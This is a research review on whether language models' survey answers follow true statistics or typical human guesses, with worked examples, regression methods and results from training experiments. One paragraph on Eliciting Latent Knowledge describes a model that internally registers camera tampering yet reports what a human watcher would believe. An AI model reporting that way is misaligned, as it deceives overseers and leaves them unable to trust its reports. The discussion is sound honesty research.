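# Do language models' answers to belief and survey questions track the truth or typical human answers?

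## Two explanations for an accurate answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is, picking one and adding it. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and people ask them much the same questions that pollsters ask the public, such as what share of the population are immigrants, whether sugar makes children hyperactive, how many people would pay to slow climate change, and whether taxes should be higher. When a model gets such a question right, it may have learned the fact, or it may have learned what people usually say on a question that people usually get right.

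A model that has learned typical human answers can appear to have learned the facts. Suppose immigrants make up 14% of a country's population, but the public's average guess is 30%. A small language model answers 60%, and a much larger one answers 30% only because it has learned what people say. Measured against the official figure, the error falls from 46 percentage points to 16, which could be mistaken for evidence that larger models have more accurate information about immigration. The error falls from 30 points to zero when the same answers are compared with the public's average guess.

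Let T be the true value, H the typical human answer (the most common or average answer among the people surveyed) and M the model's answer. Here T = 14, H = 30, and M drops from 60 in the small model to 30 in the larger one. The usual measure of error, |M − T|, shrank because T and H are both below 60, so moving toward H also brought M closer to T. That measure alone cannot show whether the models' answers are approaching H or are approaching T and have only reached 30 so far. A still larger model might show which, depending on whether its answer stays near 30 or falls further. The evidence has to come from divergent questions, on which T and H clearly differ, because T and H are the same when the public is right. The formal tests build on divergent questions.

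The immigration item concerns a statistical belief, which is a belief about a measurable quantity in a population, such as a share, a rate or an average. For a model, "belief" refers to the answer it gives, without implying that models believe things as people do.

### Where a model's answers come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as one stage of building a language model. In this stage, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples to predict the next piece of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to behave as an assistant.

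Training a model to predict text does not directly reward truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a base model as an approximation to the distribution of its training text, and any large body of text contains errors and half-truths as well as facts. The best prediction after "According to the census, immigrants make up" is 14%. After "My brother-in-law reckons immigrants make up", 30% is probably a better prediction. A bare question doesn't indicate who is answering, so the model could continue it as either kind of text.

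Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers may give the model sample answers to imitate, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding. These methods could favor different answers to the immigration item. A rater who believes the figure is 30% may mark down an answer of 14% unless they look the figure up. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of the errors that base models copy from their training text, including common misconceptions, so it can change the substance of answers as well as their tone.

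"Scale" means a model's size in parameters together with the data and computing power used to train it. Developers have usually increased all three at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them improved an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A small model from 2021 and a large one from 2026 therefore differ in size, data, post-training and amount of reasoning, and also in training cutoff, the date after which nothing is in the training data. The effect of size is easier to see by comparing models of different sizes from one family, trained in the same way.

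### Four kinds of question

What counts as an accurate answer depends on the question, and four kinds come up in this research.

Statistics with an official figure are the simplest case. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) distinguishes factual knowledge, such as the capital of England, from probabilistic knowledge, such as the likely sex of a computer science graduate in the United States. It draws its questions from ten American datasets, including the census bureau's yearly survey, federal health surveys and FBI arrest statistics. An accurate answer here is one close to T. A researcher can ask whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana and measure the probability the model assigns to "yes", or ask directly for the probability that such a person has used it. The two results may differ, and only the direct question makes clear that the researcher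 wants a statistic.

T is also less certain than the word "true" suggests. Most official figures are estimates from samples, which is why Plečko and colleagues give a full score to any model whose answers they cannot statistically distinguish from the survey data. Figures also go out of date, and a model's training data can only include those published before its cutoff. Forecasts belong in the same category as official statistics, except that T becomes known later.

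When a question concerns a common misconception, the correct answer often differs from the typical human answer. But a falsehood can be well known without most people believing it. If most people surveyed know that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive, a model that copies typical human answers will also answer correctly.

Questions about what other people think are trickier, because the same number can be right or wrong depending on how the question is worded. In the Global Climate Change Survey, conducted in 2021 and 2022, people in 125 countries reported whether they would give at least 1% of their household income each month to address climate change, and how willing they thought others in their country would be. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used the survey to test whether models could predict those perceptions. The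 correct answer in that test is the public's guess about other people, so a model that reproduces a mistaken guess is accurate. The same answer would be wrong if the model were asked how many people are actually willing.

Unlike the question about the immigrant share, an opinion question such as whether taxes should be higher has no true answer (T). "Accurate" can only mean that the model's answers resemble those of some group of people. Researchers have to name the group, since American adults, adults worldwide and people who write a lot online will answer differently. They also have to say whether the model should match the group's most common answer or its whole spread of answers. If 55% of a population favours a tax and 45% opposes it, a model that answers "favour" every time matches the most common answer but leaves out the 45% who are opposed.

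### The rival explanations

The most favourable explanation is truth-tracking, meaning that the model's answers follow the correct value even where most people get it wrong. A model could learn this from text, because training text includes census tables as well as talk about immigrants. A model that reasons in steps can also sometimes work out a figure that was not in its training text, for example by adding up regional totals.

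The sceptical explanation is that the model follows the typical human answer. In AI safety research, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will record when someone could tamper with them. The model may represent the tampering internally but, when questioned, still report what a person watching the screen would believe. Honest reporting and imitation of the person earn the same reward on every training question that the person can judge correctly, so, as the essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, such training does not favour either one. Similarly, a model that answers 30% on the immigration item might still represent the 14% figure internally.

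The model may also be repeating the published or expert answer, a possibility that falls between these two explanations. For most purposes that answer is as good as the truth, and most people get their facts the same way. This explanation differs from T when the published figure is out of date, the experts share a mistake, or nobody has published an answer. Accuracy also depends on how often a fact appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get widely repeated facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, though, they expect a base model's error rate to be at least the share of such facts that appear only once in its training text. This bound doesn't apply directly to population statistics, which are less arbitrary than birthdays because neighbouring figures give some guidance.

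A model might instead give an idealised or approved answer, describing how things ought to be. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) tested this early on, with a model that is now old. It asked the model for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and a sample value, and did the same for other everyday quantities. The sample fell on the ideal side of the model's own average in 24 of 36 categories, a modest tilt given that chance would produce about 18.

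*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) collected two verdicts from models on each scenario, one descriptive (how things are) and one normative (how they should be). GPT-5.5's descriptive verdict was "equal" in all 150 hiring scenarios, but its normative verdict was something else in 66 of them. The identical descriptive verdicts look more like a safe answer than a judgment of each case. A simple preference for the word "equal" can't explain them, because it would have made the normative verdicts "equal" too. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) states the general suspicion in its title. "Alignment" is a common name for the part of post-training that shapes a model's conduct.

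An accurate answer may come from a response habit unrelated to the question's content, such as favouring the first option in a list, the letter A, or round numbers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models' survey answers shift with the order and labelling of the options, and warns against reading them as direct measurements of what a population believes. Plečko and colleagues guard against these effects by asking each multiple-choice question with the options in every possible order, or in 120 random orders if there are more than 120, and averaging the results.

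The two explanations lead to different expectations about larger models. The middle column of the table applies each one to the invented item, where T is 14 and H is 30.

| What the model follows | A larger model's answer to the invented item | Pattern over many questions |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Moves toward 14 | Error against T keeps falling, on divergent questions too |
| The typical human answer | Moves toward 30 and stays there | Error against T falls at first, then levels off at the gap between H and T |
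| The published or expert answer | Moves toward the figure in print, which is 14 if the source is current | Error falls soonest on much-repeated facts, and little where nothing is in print |
| An idealised or approved answer | Moves toward whatever figure raters find acceptable | Errors lean in the approved direction, and depend more on post-training than on size |
| A habit of responding | Depends on the layout of the question | No steady approach to T or H; answers change when the options change places |

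Real models are unlikely to fit one row. The same model could repeat the published answer on national populations, the typical human answer on crime and an approved answer on differences between ethnic groups. An answer of 20% to the immigration question could come from a model partly swayed by the public's answers or from one trained on an old census. A small model may also score badly mainly because of its answering habits. If a larger model doesn't have those habits, its score improves whether its answers follow the truth or the public, so even a steady gain in accuracy may not mean that larger models follow the truth more closely.

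### Who needs which answer

People already use language models as reference works. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 42% reported using chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who asks for the share of immigrants wants the correct figure, 14%, but a model that has learned the typical human answer will give 30%, which may be the mistake they were hoping to check.

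Survey researchers often want the typical human answer instead. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election study and had it answer in their place, a method they called silicon sampling. For this use, the right answer to the immigration question is 30, and a model that answers 14 is off by 16 points. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a review in which silicon sampling accounts for 34% of the papers on language models and surveys. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) counts "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers" in the field but doubts that any of it is a good idea. Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimated the American public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including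 Republicans and Black adults.

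## How to tell truth-tracking from typical answers in the data

To find out which explanation fits a model, researchers first need three numbers for each question. The true value, T, comes from an official source and must refer to the same year and population as the question. The typical human answer, H, comes from a survey that asked people the question in the same words. The model's answer, M, should be an average over repeated runs and several wordings, because small changes in a request can change it. For example, in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models list several candidate estimates for each probability problem. Asking them to also weight each candidate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

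### The truth weight

For a single question, the truth weight w is the share of the distance from H to T that the model's answer has covered:

w = (M − H) / (T − H)

A model that gives the typical human answer has w = 0, and one that gives the true value has w = 1. On the immigration item, where T = 14 and H = 30, an answer of 20 gives w = (20 − 30) / (14 − 30), or about 0.63. The value of w can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The small model that answered 60 has w = −1.9, and an answer of 10, which overshoots the truth, has w = 1.25.

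Questions with T close to H carry little or no information because the gap between T and H is the denominator of w. If the two are equal, w is undefined. If they are one point apart, a one-point change in M can move w from 0 to 1. With a gap of 16 points, the same change moves w by only about 0.06.

Surveys include some questions that people typically answer correctly and others that they typically get wrong. In the spring of 2025, YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the shares of adults who are transgender, own a gun, have a college degree, have a pet and own a car. The average guess for college degrees was very close to the true share, so a model that gets that share right could have learned it from statistics or from people. The average guesses for the other four were clearly wrong. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found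 that every demographic group underestimated that support by at least 20%. People with doctorates underestimated it by 27%, and people with 12 years of schooling but no diploma by 28%. Because the error is shared, surveying better-educated people would barely bring H closer to T.

### A worked example

The table gives five shares, in percent, for an invented country. H is the public's average guess. Larger models A and B are two possible results of adding parameters to the small model.

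| Share of the population | T | H | Small model | Larger model A | Larger model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 14 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Vegetarians | 5 | 21 | 11 | 21 | 8 |
| University graduates | 35 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 37 |
| Pet owners | 66 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Car owners | 90 | 74 | 64 | 74 | 88 |
| Average error against T | | | 23.4 | 12.8 | 3.4 |
| Average w, divergent questions | | | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

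If the developer gets model A, the model has only learned to give the public's answers, and w is zero before and after. Its average error still falls from 23.4 points to 12.8, which would look like a large gain in knowledge on an ordinary benchmark. Nearly half of the improvement comes from the question about graduates, where the answer moved from 60 to 35 and it is impossible to tell whether it moved toward T or H. If the developer gets model B, w rises from 0 to 0.77, and it is high on each of the four divergent questions, ranging from 0.63 to 0.88.

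The two zeros in the last row have different causes. Model A scores zero on every divergent question, while the small model's scores of −1.9, 0.6, 1.9 and −0.6 happen to cancel out. An average truth weight therefore needs its spread reported with it, because the average alone can't distinguish a model that answers almost at random from one that copies the public.

Plain averaging has another weakness, which doesn't show in the table because all four gaps are 16 points wide. If a question has a gap of only two points, its w can be very large and dominate the average. A safer average gives wide gaps more influence. It is the sum of (M − H) × (T − H) across all questions, divided by the sum of the squared gaps.

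### Fitting many questions at once

Rearranging the definition of w gives M = wT + (1 − w)H, so the model's answer is a mixture of the true value and the typical human answer. With many questions, a researcher can let the data choose the two weights separately by fitting a regression:

M = a + bT + cH + error

The coefficient b is how much M tends to rise when T is one point higher and H is the same, and c is how much M tends to rise when H is one point higher and T is the same. The constant a absorbs any general tendency to answer high or low. A model that tracks the truth should have b near 1 and c near 0, while a model that follows typical human answers should have b near 0 and c near 1. A model that answers at random should have both near 0 and a large leftover error, which distinguishes it from a model that follows human answers more clearly than an average of w does.

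The regression needs far more than five questions, because T and H usually rise and fall together. People know that car owners outnumber vegetarians even if they misjudge both numbers. In the invented country, the correlation between T and H is 0.98, and fitting the small model's answers gives b = 1.2 and c = −1.2. But the standard error of b is 1.7, so the data are compatible with almost any value of b and don't show that the model tracks the truth. The fit gives b = 0.66 and c = 0.44 for model B, and it recovers exactly the right weights (0 and 1) only for model A, which copies H without any noise.

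Adding questions helps most when they reduce the correlation between the truth (T) and the typical human answer (H). Questions about two countries whose publics both guess 30% immigrants, when the true shares are 14% and 25%, help more than a dozen questions on which the public is roughly right. *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) measured distance from T and from H separately for occupations, but this doesn't show which one a model follows, because a model that follows one will also end up fairly close to the other.

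H is an estimate, and errors in it can make a model look more truth-tracking than it is. Suppose a model reproduces the public's real average exactly, but the survey's estimate of that average has a random error of about 3 points. The error enters both M − H and T − H with the same sign, so the two differences move together and the copying model gets a positive truth weight. Under the weighted average described above, that weight is roughly 3² / (gap² + 3²), where the gap is the real difference between T and H. The weight is a negligible 0.03 when the gap is 16 points, but 0.36 when it is 4. Divergent questions should therefore have gaps several times larger than the survey's margin of error.

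Even a perfect survey would not settle what H is, because H depends on how the question is presented and who answers it. YouGov showed half of its respondents a note saying how many people make up 3% and 20% of American adults. Their estimates fell across the board, which made them more accurate for small groups and less accurate for large ones. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (Eminente, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 866 Americans in which people of color overestimated their own share of the national population more often than white respondents did. A comparison between a model and H is only as good as the match between the survey's respondents and the people who wrote the model's training text, and nobody has a survey of those writers.

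### When the answers are options instead of numbers

On multiple-choice questions, a model's wrong answers can show whether it follows typical human answers when it doesn't follow the truth. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option exam questions and records of which options students had picked. They measured how often a model's wrong answer was also the students' most common wrong answer. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, matched 51.6% of the time, and larger models reached about 59%.

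Accuracy rose sharply over part of the same range, from 44% for the half-billion-parameter model to 66% for the three-billion-parameter version. The larger models made fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes looked more like those of students. Part of that resemblance may arise because a larger model no longer fails the easy questions, and the hard ones it still fails may have an especially tempting wrong option. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare the models on the same questions, including those the larger model gets right.

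Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models classic psychology questions and sorted each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither. The third category catches random answers. On ten questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. On six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, the larger, newer model gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three, and the older Claude 2 one. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Many of the questions come from famous papers that also print the solution, so the models could have learned the rational answers from those papers.

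### What else changes when a model gets larger

Because small models answer nearly at random, almost any regularity in a larger model's answers looks like progress. In the invented example, the small model's answers average 13 points too high. If a larger model corrected only that bias and learned nothing about any of the five groups, the average error would still fall from 23.4 points to about 18. Two small models can also give different answers when they differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. *PolyPythias (2025)* provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, so that researchers can check whether a difference between sizes is larger than the differences between runs.

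Models of different sizes usually also differ in data, training cutoff and post-training. They may also differ in their use of web search, and a model that looks up the census figure will have w = 1 whatever it learned in training. The standard example for comparisons within one family is *Pythia (2023)*, a suite of base models trained on the same data in the same order. As *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training (2025)* points out, only the parameter count varies, so a change in w from one size to the next can be attributed to size. However, the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and no post-training, so the result may not apply to current assistants. Commercial families such as Gemini Pro and Flash are closer to what people use, but outsiders can't check that the models within each family were trained the same way.

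### Why people misjudge group sizes

People's errors about proportions follow a pattern: they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that most of this error has little to do with the groups. In their account, people think about a proportion p in terms of its log-odds, r = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, −1.8 at 14% and 2.2 at 90%. Because they are unsure, they mix what they perceive with what they expect of proportions in general:

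r′ = γr + (1 − γ) ln δ

The number γ is the weight on their own perception, and δ is the typical proportion expressed as odds, so δ = 1 means 50%. Turning the result back into a proportion gives the predicted estimate:

ψ(p) = δ^(1−γ) p^γ / [δ^(1−γ) p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

With γ = 1, the estimate equals the perception. With γ = 0.47 and δ = 1, a person who correctly perceives the immigrant share as 14% will say 30%. The same settings turn 5% into 20% and 90% into 74%, close to the invented public's guesses for vegetarians and car owners. Someone with accurate information can therefore give a mistaken estimate by hedging.

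Landy and colleagues tested the formula on two international surveys, assuming that everyone had perceived the true values. In the first, with 11,527 people in 14 countries, estimates were typically 17 percentage points from the true values but only 6 from the formula's predictions. In the second, on the foreign-born share in 20 European countries, they were typically 9 points from the true values and 5 from the predictions. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority*, extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found the same errors in estimates of how many people hold passports or own washing machines.

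Researchers disagree about whether hedging fully explains why people overestimate minorities. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that minorities also stand out in perception and memory. When 45% of the faces they showed were Black, participants' estimates averaged above 50%. Hedging toward an expected minority share below 50% can't produce that result. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, had disputed the social explanation for earlier findings, noting that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones.

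A model whose answers follow the same curve, such as 30% when the true figure is 14% and 74% when it is 90%, might have learned it from human estimates. But the curve could also come from the model's own hedging. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate quantities such as the ratio between two line lengths. Some of the answers drifted toward the middle of the range, as people's do, even though the stimuli were new and there were no human guesses about them to copy.

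This is a serious problem for the truth weight. A model that has learned the 14% figure but hedges and answers 30% gets w = 0, the same as a model that copies human answers. The regression only partly avoids the problem. If people followed the curve exactly, the log-odds of H would be a straight-line function of the log-odds of T, and no regression on log-odds could separate b from c.

The useful evidence comes from questions where people's guesses depart from their own curve. In the invented country, the formula predicts guesses of 43% for graduates and 58% for pet owners, but the public guesses 35% and 50%. A model that hedged independently would not be expected to fall about eight points below the formula on those two items, so if it did, copying would be the better explanation. Such departures also occur in real surveys. Landy and colleagues found that in most countries, people's estimates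 of immigration were lower than the curve predicted.

### Would the answer have changed?

In 1981, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test for whether a belief tracks the truth, which is what these measurements are meant to detect. Under his sensitivity condition, the person would not have held the belief had it been false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Nozick required the person to use the same method in both cases. A correct belief can fail this test. Someone who reads a stopped clock at noon, when it happens to show noon, gets the time right but would have given the same answer an hour later.

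One test of whether a model tracks the truth is whether its answer would have changed if the fact had been different but people's opinions had stayed the same. If the immigrant share had been 20% and the public had still guessed 30%, a truth-tracking model would have answered about 20%, while a model that follows typical human answers would still have answered 30%. A model that repeats the census table would also pass, because the table would have listed 20%, so the test can't distinguish tracking a fact from repeating an accurate publication of it.

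Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. One reason is that it implies people can know they have hands but can't know they aren't handless victims of a deceiving demon, since such victims would also believe they weren't. That objection matters little for a test about census figures. A more practical limit is that sensitivity can't be used to test beliefs about mathematical truths, which could not have been false.

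The cleanest experiment would be to train a model twice, on texts identical except for the official figure. A cheaper approximation is to compare countries or years in which the public's guesses are similar but the true values differ, which is what b in the regression measures. But such countries also differ in other ways.

Researchers can also change a fact in the question. Jhang gave models the same scenario with a condition that affects 1%, 10% or 30% of people, and a test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of people without the condition. A person who tests positive then has an 8%, 50% or 79% chance of having the condition. When a model's answers are plotted against these base rates, both in log-odds, the slope is 1 if the model uses the base rate properly and 0 if it ignores it, as people often do.

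Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked them to predict the next ones. They varied the correct answer by changing how strongly each value depended on the one before. People tend to forecast as if that dependence were stronger than it is. The smaller models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made the same mistake, while the larger ones came close to the true dependence. The series had no published answer, so copying one can't explain the result.

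Both experiments show the model the relevant information, so they test whether it uses that information, not whether the figures it learned in training track the facts. Questions about events after the training cutoff avoid this limitation, because the model has to rely on what it learned earlier and can't have copied the outcome from its training data.

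## How training turns many human answers into one

During pre-training, a model's penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that 40% of the passages answering some question give the right answer and the other 60% give the same wrong one. A model that assigns 40% to the right answer and 60% to the wrong one has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that assigns 90% to the right answer and 10% to the wrong one has an average penalty of 1.42, because its penalty is large whenever a passage gives the wrong answer. The lowest average penalty comes from frequency matching, or giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text.

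A model that perfectly matches how often writers give each answer assigns a probability to each one. It produces a single answer only when a program picks from those probabilities. If someone asks it the question a hundred times, it will give the right answer about 40 times, much as if a different writer had replied each time.

### Choosing the likeliest answer is a vote

A setting called temperature controls how the program picks an answer. At temperature 1, the program draws answers with the model's probabilities. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which favours answers that were already likely. As τ approaches zero, the program always gives the most likely answer. For a frequency-matching model, that is the most common answer in the training passages, as in a vote where each passage counts once.

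The table applies this to two questions for which 40% of passages give the correct answer. For one question, the remaining 60% are split evenly among twelve wrong answers, with 5% each. For the other, they all give the same wrong answer.

| Temperature | Chance of the right answer, scattered errors | Chance of the right answer, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
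| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

With the same setting, the model is almost always right on one question and always wrong on the other. The right answer wins if it has more support than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If 40% of passages are right, a wrong answer wins once more than two-thirds of the mistaken passages give that same answer.

When a question asks for a quantity, a model could also settle near the average of many different guesses. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists this as one way for an imitator to outdo the people it imitates, because the error of an average is smaller than the average error. On the immigration item, where the true share is 14% and the average guess is 30%, suppose individual guesses have a standard deviation of 15 points. A typical person is then off by about 22 points (the square root of 16² + 15²), while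 the average guess is off by 16. Averaging removes the scatter but not the shared error of 16 points. A model that gives the typical human answer would therefore meet the weakest of Cunningham's standards for "superhuman" performance, a smaller error than people have on average.

### When a model can beat everyone it learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when voting lets a model outperform the best of the experts who produced its training data. In their setting, there are k experts, and a randomly chosen expert answers each question. With unlimited data, the model that predicts best is the plain average of the experts:

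f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. If a model draws answers from this average at temperature 1, its expected score is the mean of the experts' scores. A mean can't exceed the highest score in the group, so imitation alone never beats the best expert in this setting. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature does beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would.

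An invented example shows what that condition requires. Three experts answer questions with four options. Each knows a different third of the subject and guesses at random on the rest, so each scores 50%. A model that learns the average of their answers gives 50% probability to the right option on any question and about 17% to each wrong one. At temperature 1 it scores 50%, the same as each expert, and at a temperature near zero it scores 100%.

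Now suppose the two experts who don't know an answer both choose the same popular wrong answer instead of guessing. Each expert then scores 33%. The averaged model gives the right answer a third of the probability and the popular wrong answer two-thirds, so at low temperature it gets every question wrong. It does worse than all three experts, even though each question had one expert who knew the answer.

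To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models received no board, rules or player ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

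The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often blunder at critical moments but make different mistakes, so the good move is still the most common choice.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Its training games contained less varied moves than the games of weaker players in positions that recur often, mainly openings and endgames, which were the only positions where the researchers could measure variety. This fits the theory's requirement that errors differ. The researchers also warn that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

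In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the test with facts instead of chess. They invented a network of fictional people, places and relations, then simulated experts who each got a fixed share of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The researchers point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so this result depends on errors being more independent than they usually are.

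### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In all of these results, the model's improvement comes from how errors are distributed, not from any tendency of training to favour truth. Krestnikov (2026) tested for such a tendency in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

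In one version of the training text, the errors were random. A solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 when the answer is 2x + 15. In another version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Both versions had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, all in the same format.

Researchers usually score such an experiment by checking whether a model gives the correct solution more probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased. Suppose an error could take any of twelve forms and the model can't predict which one will appear. A model that only matches frequencies gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. The correct solution gets twelve times the probability of any single wrong one, even though the model doesn't favour the truth, just as errors in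 the table above lost the vote because they were scattered.

His alternative is to add up the probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

Each problem appears once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, whether there are two possible errors or thirty. This is the null score, which indicates no preference either way. A model that reliably scores higher gives the correct solution more probability than frequency alone would. Krestnikov also used a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with only one solution, right or wrong, and the null score was again 50%.

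| Parameters | Share for the correct solution, random errors (%) | Random errors, second corpus (%) | One consistent false rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 50.2 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 57.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 59.0 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 59.4 | 48.8 |

The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points more than frequency matching predicts. The biased comparison with a single error would have given 77.6%. Small models also spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low scores don't show that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no errors, the largest scored 99.7% but the smallest only 64.1%.

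The correct solution had no advantage at any size when the false solutions followed one consistent rule. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probability. When both solutions had the same length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

When the false rule was also more common than the correct one, the model usually ranked the false solution higher. It did so in 72% of pairs when 40% of the solutions were correct and 60% false, and in 90% when only 20% were correct. Random errors misled the model less. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

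### Why the compression explanation failed

Krestnikov first explained these results by compression. A correct rule is short and covers thousands of problems, but a model has to store random errors one at a time. A model under pressure to describe its training text compactly might therefore favour the correct rule. A consistent false rule is about as short, which would explain why it survived.

If that were right, more complicated falsehoods should lose more probability. Krestnikov tested this by choosing at random from several false rules for each problem, instead of always using one. With two rules, the smallest model ranked the correct solution above one false solution in 79% of pairs, up from 47% with one rule. An early version of the paper treated this increase as its main evidence. But the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the false solutions together had as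 much probability as before, divided between two forms.

Krestnikov then made a single false rule harder to store by having it use 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the number of constants increased, at 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the training text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible wrong solutions fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. He withdrew the claim that more complicated falsehoods lose more probability, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than an explanation he has measured. The version with one constant was also an exception to his main finding, because it was a consistent false rule and the correct solution still scored above 50% against it at every model size.

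Predictability fits the results better. In a further experiment, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. The last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset, a pattern that a model can learn. Krestnikov scored the result against the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers he used for random errors.

| How the corpus chose wrong answers | 418 million parameters (%) | 1.12 billion (%) | 3.08 billion (%) |
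|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| By one consistent rule | 50.2 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| By a digit the model can see | 44.7 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| No wrong answers in the text | 97.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

When the models could learn how the corpus chose its errors, the correct answer's share fell below 50%. The low share could come from a switch to the false system or from lower confidence in the correct answer, and the saved data can't separate the two explanations. But at 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared with the specific wrong answer that the pattern selected. The random and learnable versions also contained different problems, so one version may have been easier to learn.

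The correct answer's share did not visibly change between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters in any condition with errors, with the amount of training held constant. If larger models do become more truthful on questions where people share an error, this experiment gives no reason to think that parameter count alone is responsible.

### From algebra to beliefs about society

The public's errors about group sizes resemble the consistent false rule more than the random errors. If people hedge as Landy and colleagues describe, one formula explains much of their error, so a model that has learned the true shares could predict the public's guesses fairly well. Krestnikov's results suggest that if text gave true and hedged figures equally often, without marking which was which, training would not eliminate either.

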